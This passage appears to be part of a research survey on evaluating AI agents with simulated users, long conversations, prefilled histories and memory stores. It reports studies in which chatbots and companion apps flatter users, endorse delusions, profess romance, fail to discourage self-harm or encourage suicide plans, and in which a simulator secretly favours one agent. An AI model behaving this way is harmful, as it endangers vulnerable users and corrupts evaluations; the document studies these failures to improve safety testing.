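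Simulators also rate agents more generously than people do. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had finished the task. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful, so that check is also a poor guide to customers' opinions.

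In both studies, paid participants acted out a written instruction. Real customers, with their own money at stake, may differ from simulators even more.

Dou and colleagues report better results with more detailed simulators. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents, and then had GPT-4o play the users. When GPT-4o received a profile of each person's knowledge and writing habits, the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The simulation cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation. However, a model had extracted each profile from the same conversation the simulator was meant to imitate, so the gain may be smaller for users without recorded conversations.

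### Simulators that favour one agent

Testers can also score a simulator's realism, but the score is useful only if it drops when the simulator is bad. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026) by deliberately adding faults to simulators. They had GPT-5.6 Terra replay the users from real sessions in which people had built things like web apps and games with an agent. Each session ran once normally and once with one of ten faults, such as changing the user's goal, stopping early or approving broken work.

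They applied three existing sets of measures, from SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together, and counted a fault as detected if any measure in a set reliably fell. The SimulatorArena and SWE-Together sets each detected six of the ten faults, and the VISTA set detected five. Their combined scores were higher for simulators told to accept broken work than for normal ones.

All three failed to detect a simulator that excused one chosen agent's errors and gave it warmer feedback, although this changed the agents' scores and ranks. A lenient customer is believable, so measures of realism have little to detect. Comparing the resulting ranking of agents with an independent one reveals the bias. SimulatorArena's set includes a check of this kind, and its score fell by 0.03, but the confidence interval included zero.

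Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built a new set of measures that detected all ten faults, though the margin on favouritism was small, with the ranking measure falling by 0.04. When a tenth of the sampled conversations came from the biased simulator, the ranking measure was barely better than chance at telling the biased sample from the normal one. It became nearly perfect only when all of them did. The measure also needs a reference ranking, which the researchers obtained from about 1,000 real sessions per agent, and someone with that much data on real users has less need of a simulator.

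The normal simulators had faults as well. One real user had asked for a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. In the replays, one agent delivered image files and another delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere, and the simulated user called both results "perfect".

### Longer conversations

Nearly all of these comparisons involve short conversations. SimulatorArena's average about seven turns. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) stops its simulated user after six, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) caps conversations at five. According to *Screen Before You Serve*, a quarter of Nubank's simulated chats ended at the limit of eight user turns, while about one in twenty of the bank's real conversations reached ten. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues allowed 30 user turns, but a tenth of the real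 sessions in their harder set ran to 65 or more. No published comparison of simulated and real users appears to cover hundreds of turns.

Most of the evidence on conversations with dozens of turns is about simulators that stop playing their part. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. Every four messages, judge models filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire about the student, scored from 0 to 54. Without any correction, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, meaning the student showed few ADHD symptoms by the end.

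In an extreme case, the simulator takes on the other side's role. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) paired customer agents with seller agents to book hotels, buy cars and order supplies. In 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of purchase, one agent, usually the customer, began to talk like its partner, typically after it had taken seven or more turns. The usual success measure did not reveal this, because 93% of all conversations still ended in a deal. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may stay in their roles better.

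Repetition is harder to judge, because people repeat themselves too. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that a third of real user turns only repeated information the user had already given. Ordinary assistant models playing the user repeated even more. Most models trained to imitate users had a different problem, with 19% to 51% of their turns contributing nothing to the task, compared with 7% for real users.

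Two models in a long conversation also influence each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on controversial topics. When two copies of one model debated, they settled into that model's typical style and content, whatever the topic. When different models debated, they moved towards each other, though unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The late part of a simulated conversation therefore reflects the habits of both the simulator and the tested model, so changing the simulator may change the late state.

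### How small differences add up

A simulator can be close to real users at every turn and still produce very different long conversations, because $P_{\text{sim}}(h)$ is a product with one factor for each message. Suppose real users object in 2% of their turns and simulated users in 1%. The chance of seven turns without an objection is 87% with real users and 93% with simulated ones, a difference few testers would notice. Over 300 turns the chances are 0.2% and 4.9%, so the simulator produces a conversation with no objections about 21 times as often.

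This calculation assumes that each turn is independent. In a conversation, each side also reacts to the other, and a small push can carry over into later turns. Let $x_t$ be how far the conversation has moved from where a real user would have taken it. If the simulator adds $\delta$ at each turn and a fraction $\rho$ of the existing gap persists, then starting from zero

$$x_{t+1} = \rho\,x_t + \delta \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad x_T = \delta\,\frac{1-\rho^T}{1-\rho}$$

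With $\delta = 0.1$, the gap after six turns is 0.47 if $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.59 if $\rho = 0.99$, so the two simulators are hard to distinguish with a six-turn test. After 300 turns, the gaps are 1.0 and 9.5.

The direction of the feedback also matters, and there is some evidence that simulators get it wrong. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four models, then had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. They scored every turn for sycophancy and estimated how each side's score depended on the other's previous one. A one-point rise in the user's sycophancy was associated with an increase of 0.151 in the model's at the next turn in the human conversations, but a decrease of 0.084 in the simulated ones. The model's influence on the user was 0.057 in both.

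Real users and models thus encouraged each other slightly, while simulated users agreed early and increasingly as the model pulled back. A test with these simulated users could miss a mutual escalation that happens with people. Relationship-seeking, in which one side treats the other as a friend, was also mutually reinforcing with real users, but neither side reinforced it in the other in simulation. This matters for tests that use simulated patients or people in crisis. These results come from regressions on short conversations with an older simulator, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect at turn 300.

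### Fixes and their effects

The simplest fix is to repeat the persona to the simulator. Leins and colleagues inserted either a two-sentence reminder or the whole persona description at intervals. Compared with no reminder, the short version slowed the drift by 22–27% and the full description by 35–38%. The most effective method used another model to compare the simulated student's latest behaviour with its behaviour at the start and write a specific correction. This slowed the drift by 87%, though the average score still fell from 26.6 to 18.9. Because the corrections are based on the simulator's own early behaviour, they keep a persona steady whether or not it resembled a real student.

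To detect drift, *SPASM* (2026) asks the simulator a fixed set of questions about its persona before each turn, outside the conversation, and compares the answers with those it gave at the start. This check may miss the drift that affects a test. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models kept answering direct questions in character while their spontaneous behaviour drifted.

Training the simulator has had mixed results. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards the simulator for consistency, and Leins and colleagues report that this reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. In *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates civic meetings, fine-tuning made speakers' recognisability change less between early and late turns, with the average change falling from 0.128 to 0.080. But in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' comparison, four small models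 built to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the similarity index, well below the best general-purpose models. A newer trained simulator, UserLM-2.0, came closest to real conversations in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, although part of that analysis covered only conversations of six turns or fewer.

Telling a simulator how people behave can make it less realistic overall. Zhou, Sun and colleagues put their own findings into a prompt for GPT-5-mini and tested it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Shekkizhar and colleagues had more success reducing role reversal, which fell to 9% when they had the agents give structured responses at selected points.

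Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the ranking holds. They defend simulators as fast and repeatable, unlike human studies. In SimulatorArena, two people working on the same document topic with the same assistant rated the interaction differently 78.5% of the time. A simulator that is too polite to every agent can also still rank them correctly, because the same error affects all of them.

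There is fairly good evidence that simulated users can rank AI systems much as real users do, even when they predict individual preferences poorly. In PRISM-X, simulated users put the four models in the same order as people did, though they matched an individual's favourite only 32% of the time, against 25% by chance. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used six simulators to rank nine agents. The best simulator's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the ranking from real users, which corresponds to about 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order. Such rankings become unreliable if the simulator favours some agents, because its errors then differ between agents.

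For long-run states, the sample of conversations with people would have to include long ones. If an agent gives in to a user a little more at every turn, it may rank the same as a firmer agent at turn 7 and much lower at turn 300. Checking only seven-turn conversations with people would confirm the early ranking but not reveal the later difference.

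## Long, distressed conversations and simulated vulnerable users

Changes in a model's behavior over a long conversation matter most when the user is suicidal or losing touch with reality. After several cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT points a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but many messages later gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

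Two months later, OpenAI reported a test of this weakness in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It collected long conversations based on real situations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable.

In May 2026, OpenAI described further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It trained ChatGPT to interpret requests in the light of earlier warning signs, so that an ordinary-looking question can call for caution if the user has talked about dying. It also added safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier warning signs that a specialised model writes and ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

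In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% and 52% respectively.

OpenAI gave no starting rates, but a rate that rises by half can't have started above 67%, and if OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it can't have started above 50%. So before the changes, ChatGPT failed at least a third of these hard suicide and self-harm cases, about half a year after OpenAI had reported 95% reliability. The results are compatible because the October test covered requests for self-harm instructions, whereas the May tests covered requests whose danger became clear only from earlier messages. Measured reliability in long conversations therefore depends heavily on which conversations the tester chooses.

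Long, distressed conversations are rare, so testers have to search for them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random replay of 200,000 messages would include about 100 of the first kind and 20 of the second, and only some of those would come late in a long conversation. Searching for difficult conversations gives testers enough cases, but OpenAI warns that its error rates on these tests don't represent average use.

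### Replaying conversations with delusional users

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed public test of this kind in *DelusionEval*. They obtained the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to chatbot use. The logs contain 391,562 messages. About 90% of the chatbot's replies came from GPT-4o, and the rest came from GPT-5.

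The researchers cut the logs into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages and looked for 16 kinds of chatbot behaviour. Most are harmful, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or professing romantic interest. Two are protective: discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence. Automatic filters picked out windows that frequently showed one of these behaviours and made sense without the earlier conversation. Eight researchers then reviewed the candidates by hand and kept 589 different histories.

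The test replays each window one user message at a time. The model under test reads the first user message and replies, and a judge model, GPT-5.1, scores the reply. The researchers then discard that reply. For the next step, the model reads the first message, the original chatbot's reply to it and the second message, and so on to the end of the window. A window with ten user messages therefore gives ten separate one-reply tests, all on the original history. If $s_{h,u}$ is 1 when the reply to user message $u$ in history $h$ shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and $U_h$ is the number of user messages in the history, the model's score is

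$$S = \frac{\sum_h \sum_{u=1}^{U_h} s_{h,u}}{\sum_h U_h}$$

Each model replied once to each message. The judge agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

#### Adding 350 earlier messages

In a separate experiment, Moore and colleagues added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each window. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies when given the window alone and in 41.1% when also given 350 earlier messages.

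The rise supports what OpenAI said about long conversations, but its size is uncertain. The researchers kept only windows with the full number of earlier messages, so windows near the start of a conversation dropped out as the context grew. The two percentages therefore come from different sets of windows, and the larger set had only 40 windows from six people. Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis with a constant set of windows for two other measures, delusional replies and discouraging violence. The score also counts every reply in a window, so some "failures" may be replies to messages that didn't call for a warning.

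Extra messages also contain more of the chatbot's earlier bad behaviour, which the tested model may copy. To separate this from the effect of length, the researchers fitted a regression:

$$y = \alpha + \beta_d\,\frac{N}{100} + \beta_p\,\frac{p}{0.1} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour, $N$ is the number of added messages, and $p$ is the share of earlier chatbot replies that already showed it. The coefficient $\beta_d$ is the effect of 100 more messages when $p$ stays the same. It was about +6 percentage points for relationship behaviour (such as romantic talk), +4 for delusional behaviour and −4 for discouraging harm. It was not distinguishable from zero for sycophancy or for helping with harm.

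So a longer history made some behaviours worse even when the chatbot's earlier record was equally bad. This differs from the stock-trading experiments of Arike and colleagues, where the record of past behaviour seemed to matter more than length. But $p$ captures only one feature of the earlier text. A user 350 messages into a delusion has also said more, and perhaps stranger, things than one who is starting out. The experiment had no filler condition, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

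#### Why the original chatbot looks worse than its own rerun

Moore and colleagues also gave the histories to GPT-4o, the model that had written most of them. It behaved much better than the original transcripts. These are the shares of replies that showed each kind of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
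| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Helping with harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the windows. Suppose a chatbot has an even chance of endorsing a delusion at each of 1,000 similar points. If researchers keep only the 500 or so points where it did, the original rate among them is 100%. When they rerun the same model at those points, it endorses the delusion at only about 250, because they selected the points by their original outcome and each rerun has an even chance again. The real selection was milder, since a window needed frequent bad behaviour and not bad behaviour in every reply, but the effect works in the same direction.

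Moore and colleagues expected a gap for this reason, but they mention another possible cause. The original chats may have had system prompts, memories from other conversations or a different version of GPT-4o, none of which the replay reproduces. About a quarter of the chatbot messages in the windows came from models the researchers could not identify.

If selection caused the gap, the rerun gives a fair estimate of how GPT-4o behaves on these histories, and the original transcripts make it look less safe than it is. If missing memories caused the gap, the replay makes every model look safer than it would be in the product. Rerunning GPT-4o on randomly chosen windows from the same logs could distinguish these explanations, because selection could not cause any gap that remained.

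Whatever the cause, comparing a new model with the original transcripts is misleading. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour is 70.6 points lower than the rate in the transcripts, but only 34.7 points lower than the rate for the rerun GPT-4o. About half of the apparent improvement therefore appears when GPT-4o is simply rerun.

Selection also affects the self-harm result. The researchers chose windows that contained the behaviour in question, so the original chatbot discouraged self-harm at least once in every window for that behaviour. GPT-5.4 might do worse in conversations where the original chatbot never did so.

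#### Whose conversation it is

Moore and colleagues point out that the histories are off-policy for every newer model. A conversation with GPT-5.4 might never have reached this point. The test is more realistic for products that switch models mid-conversation. By October 2025, OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations that had begun with other models to safer models.

Privacy limits the method more than cost does. The researchers used software to replace names and other identifying details, then checked the 20-message windows by hand. They could not reliably check histories of several hundred messages this way, so they did not release them, and outsiders can't repeat the 350-message experiment.

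Anonymising can also damage the text. In one published excerpt, a user describes reading Isaac Asimov's *The Caves of Steel*. The novel's detective, Elijah Baley, appears as "Elizabeth Johnson" and, a few words later, apparently as "Elizabeth Edwards". These changes may make the user seem more confused to a model than they were. Moore and colleagues also suspect that the invented names could reveal to a model that it is being tested.

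### Recovering from an older model's mistakes

In December 2025, Anthropic published results from a similar test, which started from conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which they had talked about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm. Older Claude models had handled some of them badly. Anthropic gave each conversation to a newer model as its own past and had it continue. The company also ran two more conventional tests, one with single messages and one with conversations of several turns. The table gives the share of appropriate responses:

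| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The models performed almost identically on single messages, but when they continued real conversations, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately about a third of the time and Opus 4.5 nine times out of ten. Single-message tests alone would have suggested that Opus 4.1 was about as safe as its successors.

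Anthropic points out that the last test measures whether a model can recover from a worse predecessor's mistakes, not how often Claude would handle a whole conversation well by itself. Anthropic compares this recovery to "steering a ship that's already moving".

Anthropic ran the same kind of test for sycophancy, with much worse results. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations not selected for bad responses, so some may have needed little correction. It attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushback, which users could find excessive, and says it reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

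In conversations with a simulated user, all three models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Opus 4.5 rarely became sycophantic in conversations it had conducted from the start, but it also rarely changed course when the earlier conversation was already sycophantic. Testers who used only one of the two methods would have reached opposite verdicts depending on which one they chose.

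Progress since then has been uneven. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the model responds to users who discuss suicide and self-harm, but said that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described the model's user wellbeing results as comparable to those of Opus 4.8.

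Anthropic ran its 2025 wellbeing tests without a system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. A test of that kind would miss a fix made in the system prompt, and an application whose developer writes a different prompt would also lack it.

### Why testers simulate people in crisis

A replay can't show how a person in crisis would have reacted to the new model. Researchers could test this directly by assigning vulnerable people to different chatbots for weeks and recording which conversations went wrong, but they would find a failure only after a person in crisis had received a harmful reply. They would also have to read some of the most private things people write. For these reasons, *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) argues for simulation in research on vulnerable people. Psychologists can play the user instead, but every conversation then takes up an expert's time.

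Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 30 vulnerable users. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and wanted one of six things from the chatbot, such as reassurance, emotional dependence or help with a risky plan. The researchers told Claude to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a safety failure. Each simulated user talked to nine chatbots three times each, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended when Claude judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns.

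A judge model rated how concerning each reply was on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings were highest for psychosis and mania and rose as conversations went on. Replies often did harm through behaviour that would support a different user, such as validating a manic user's confidence. Replies to simulated users without a vulnerability got significantly lower ratings, so the danger depended on the user. The rise over turns is weaker evidence that length itself makes replies worse, because the simulator pushed for a failure throughout and had more time to find one in longer conversations.

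The choice of simulator and judge also made a difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest chatbot, with an average rating of 1.02 when Claude filled both roles. Its rating rose to 1.9 when GPT-5 replaced Claude. The researchers compared this with the other chatbots' ratings from the Claude-run audit, where the next best scored 3.02. Sonnet 4.5 may well still be the safest under GPT-5, but that comparison mixes two audits.

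#### The same distress with and without a delusion

Simulation also allows experiments that are impossible with logs, such as changing one thing about a user while keeping the rest the same. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues wrote 30 personas based on 40 reported cases of chatbot-reinforced delusion. Each persona talked to six models for 16 turns, once with a delusion and once with the same distress but no delusion.

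In the conversations with a delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed it in fewer than 5% of their replies, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53–61%. In the last phase, when the user spoke of self-harm or of hurting others, OLMo-3-7B directed a distressed user towards help in 37.2% of its replies without a delusion and 8.3% with one. When Aquilina and colleagues had the models assess the user's distress before replying, the models identified it almost as often with a delusion as without, so the weaker models detected the danger but didn't act on it.

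The researchers suggest that each premise a model leaves unchallenged makes it harder to intervene later. In the conversations with a delusion, longer runs of accepted premises went with fewer interventions ($r = -0.44$), while in the other conversations they went with slightly more ($r = +0.26$). These are correlations, so the first may only show that weak models both accept premises for longer and intervene less.

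They also varied how quickly the distress grew. Moderate distress began at turn 5, 9 or 11, and talk of self-harm or violence always began at turn 13. The pace made almost no difference to the results in this 16-turn test, but that is weak evidence about someone who declines over months, since the schedules differed by at most six turns.

One attempted fix, relevant to how products handle long histories, was to have the weaker models summarize the conversation before each reply. The odds of a safety intervention fell by about 40%. Aquilina and colleagues suspect this happened because the summary repeated the delusional content. OpenAI's safety summaries, which record only safety-relevant facts, had the opposite effect on a stronger model, so a summary's content may matter more than whether there is one.

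#### Testing companion apps

All these tests examine a model on its own, but lonely or distressed people often use companion apps, whose prompts and characters also affect the replies. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested six of these products by having simulated users chat through the public interfaces. The researchers work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body, and the research group FAR.AI. They wrote six personas, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, each with one version who has suicidal thoughts and another who has a suicide plan. They ran each version ten times on each of eight product configurations, producing 960 conversations of 20 turns.

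GPT-5.4 counted harmful behaviours, such as encouraging the plan or validating hopelessness. This is the share of conversations with at least five of them:

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
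| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, but this did little to prevent harmful replies. The companion apps showed far more harmful behaviours when the user had a plan, whereas GPT-5.5 did better in that condition.

The differences are too large to be due to chance, but the counts depend on one judge model. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours and mostly agreed with them, but did not check the judge's labels on the conversations. Liao and colleagues caution that the judge may be more sensitive when a user mentions an explicit plan, which would exaggerate the differences between the two versions.

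### How closely simulated users resemble people in crisis

Conversations of 10, 16 or 20 turns are short for this subject. Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns because most conversations in their pilot runs of 10 to 30 turns had converged by about turn 15. But a conversation between two language models may converge because the simulator stops producing new material or starts repeating itself, while new things keep happening to a real person in crisis. Moore and colleagues' longest histories contain several hundred messages. Aquilina and colleagues say that their 16-turn conversations fall short of the prolonged use described in published case reports.

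Some evidence suggests that the simulated users are believable over short stretches. In a study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges and judged 44% genuine, another 36% broadly plausible, and only 1% clearly artificial. The clinicians agreed only moderately with each other about how concerning a chatbot's reply was ($r = 0.41$), and slightly less than they agreed with the judge model ($r = 0.49$). OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict on a response 71–77% of the time. Part of the uncertainty in all these scores therefore comes from disagreement about what a good reply is, which a better simulator would not remove.

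Ratings of realism cover only how a simulated user sounds, but SimAI also tries to model the causes of the user's behaviour. For each simulated patient, one model builds a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours and triggers. For example, anxiety may lead to avoidance, and avoidance to isolation. A second model uses the network to play the patient. Some links start out hidden and become active when the conversation touches on them, as when a patient begins to talk about something they had not recognised at first.

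Li and colleagues trained the second model by having the first one rebuild the network from finished conversations. They rewarded the conversations that let it recover the original network most accurately. They based the networks on 516 published psychotherapy cases.

Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each interviewed SimAI and three older patient simulators for 15 minutes apiece. SimAI had the highest average authenticity rating, 4.60 out of 5. One participant singled out its short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb". Such answers are a clear improvement on the polite, talkative replies that ordinary assistant models give when simulating patients. SimAI scored lower for staying in role, 3.87 against 4.47 for the best older simulator, possibly because its patients varied more.

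These ratings support SimAI's use in training therapists more than its use in testing chatbots. The published cases describe people who reached a therapist, and the first training transcripts for the simulated patient came from another language model talking to a simulated therapist. Someone who confides in a chatbot may behave differently from a patient in an interview. Li and colleagues say the rebuilt networks are consistent with the design but don't establish that real patients work this way. They call for checks against long-term records of real people.

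### Comparing and combining the two methods

Grok models were among the worst performers in both replays and simulations. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions in 62.3% of its replies to Moore and colleagues' histories, the highest rate of any model they tested. Grok 4 received the worst ratings in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, and Grok 4.3 did about as badly as the companion apps.

The studies agree less on which models do best. On the real histories, Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions in 12.3% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. In each simulation study, the newest Claude model was about as safe as the newest OpenAI model or safer. The two did equally well in Aquilina and colleagues' conversations, and Claude was safer in Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and GPT-5 averaged 3.02. The studies tested different model versions and used different judges, so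 this is weak evidence of a real reversal. A reversal would fit with Anthropic's own results, though, in which a model that behaved well from the start of a conversation often failed to correct a bad conversation that it took over partway through.

Combining prefilled histories with simulated users can make up for some of each method's weaknesses, because the model starts deep in a long conversation and the user can still react. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 prefilled histories, then had 42 SimAI users continue the conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest and GPT-4o the riskiest. The result depends on both the prefilled history and the simulated user being realistic.

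Aquilina and colleagues propose a different combination of methods for comparing safeguards. Their simulated user responded to each reply, so conversations with different safeguards soon diverged, and a difference at turn 14 could come from the safeguard or from the earlier conversation. They suggest replaying a fixed history under each safeguard, or generating several replies from the same point, to measure a safeguard's effect on the next reply. Letting the simulated user continue shows how that reply affects the rest of the conversation.

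## Filling an agent's memory store before the test

A companion app or personal assistant that remembers its user can be in a long-run state at the start of a new conversation, because it has months of notes about the user and puts some of them into the context. To reproduce this state, testers have to fill the memory store. A long prefilled conversation would give the model much of the same information, but in a different form than in deployment.

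Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, describe how three widely used memory products work: Mem0, MemOS and Zep. The common steps are:

1. **Write.** A language model reads a conversation and extracts short statements, such as "the user is vegetarian".
2. **Index.** The system files the statements so that it can find them again. Mem0 keeps plain text, Zep builds a graph of linked facts, and MemOS adds details such as the period a statement applies to.
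3. **Retrieve.** When the user sends a new message, the system looks for records that bear on it.
4. **Insert.** The harness adds these records to the prompt, often as a bulleted list.

According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini seem to add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation rather than searching for relevant ones.

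Let $K_j$ be the store after session $j$, $s_j$ the conversation in that session, and $q$ the first message of a new session. Then

$$K_j = \text{write}(K_{j-1},\, s_j), \qquad c = \text{system prompt} + \text{fetch}(K_n,\, q) + q$$

The model reads only $c$, which can be very short. In one of Bensal and colleagues' tests, Mem0 returned an average of 1.3 records, or 47 tokens. Anything the write step leaves out is unavailable later. Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context as an Environment* that the system has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what later tasks will need.

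### Inserting records or letting the system write them

Testers can fill a memory store by writing the records themselves, which sets $K_n$ directly. They can also feed past conversations $s_1, \dots, s_n$ through the memory system and let it write its own records, which is called ingestion.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models by putting 4 to 16 short statements about an invented user into the system prompt and then asking a single question. Some questions had a neutral answer, but a stored belief might sway the model's response. The median model gave at least one kind of bad answer to 97% of these. The median failure rate was 53% on questions where a record from one part of the user's life might intrude on an answer about another. We can infer little about deployment from these figures, because the researchers used a search algorithm that kept varying the records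 and questions to find combinations that made models fail. They therefore measured $f(h)$ on stores chosen because $f(h)$ was high.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, let the agents write their own records. In a five-turn chat, a user makes a dubious claim. The researchers then delete the conversation, keep the files the agent wrote, and ask three questions in a new chat. In one example, the user insists that throwing things away is never right and calls the alternative "Sentimental Archiving". The agent records this as a preference. Later, when the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent recommends cataloguing every item.

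Across 16 models and two open-source harnesses, the later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. The second figure is above zero because agents can give the same answer to the questions without any memory. The agents chose whether to save the claim, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. The gap was still 28.4 points between runs of the same task and 25.3 points between runs with the same model and harness.

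These results show what a tester misses by inserting the record. If $w$ is the probability that the agent saves the claim, the overall failure rate is

$$w\, f_{\text{saved}} + (1-w)\, f_{\text{unsaved}}$$

and inserting a record sets $w$ to 1. The newest models in four families, including GPT-6 Sol, saved the claim in only 10% to 30% of runs. They failed in 40.8% of runs with a saved claim and 16.8% of runs without one. If $w$ is 20%, the overall rate is about 22%, and a test with inserted records would report nearly twice that.

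Inserted records can also make a model look safer than it is. A tester would probably record a claim as "the user believes that…", but when agents wrote their own notes, they gave the claim more authority than the user had in 38.8% of runs and dropped its source in 25%. Later answers followed the claim most often when the note presented it as a settled fact or preference.

### Years of messages from one side of the conversation

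The best-known tests of memory use fixed transcripts. In LongMemEval, from 2025, a system reads a user's past conversations with an assistant and answers questions about them. Lin and colleagues describe a version with about 50 sessions per question (115,000 tokens) and another with about 500 (1.5 million tokens). Their system scored 94.8% on the smaller version, and several memory products have reported similar scores.

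A fixed transcript contains replies that the tested agent didn't write, so it is off-policy. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) provides only the user's messages, because each agent would reply differently. The tested agent answers them in order and builds its own memory as it goes.

The benchmark has three invented users: a startup CEO, an infrastructure engineer and a product manager. For each one, a language model drafted a life story spanning several years, then quarterly plans, weekly events and individual conversations. Before the model wrote a conversation, the researchers carried out the planned events in simulated apps, for example by moving a meeting in the calendar. The model then wrote the user's messages using the resulting app records, so that the messages would match them. Each history contains about 500,000 tokens of user messages.

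The agent is tested on what it does. In one task, the CEO mentions in January still going to Blue Bottle when out early enough. The later request is "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup", and the agent has to order from Blue Bottle. A question such as "Which café does the user like?" would have revealed that there was something to remember. Rathi and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.6 Luna passed it twice when given the relevant messages and failed it twice without them.

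The best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna with Mem0, completed 70.7% of the 600 tasks. This result calls for some caution because the researchers work for Mem0, and their check removed any task that Luna couldn't do but not tasks that were too hard for other models.

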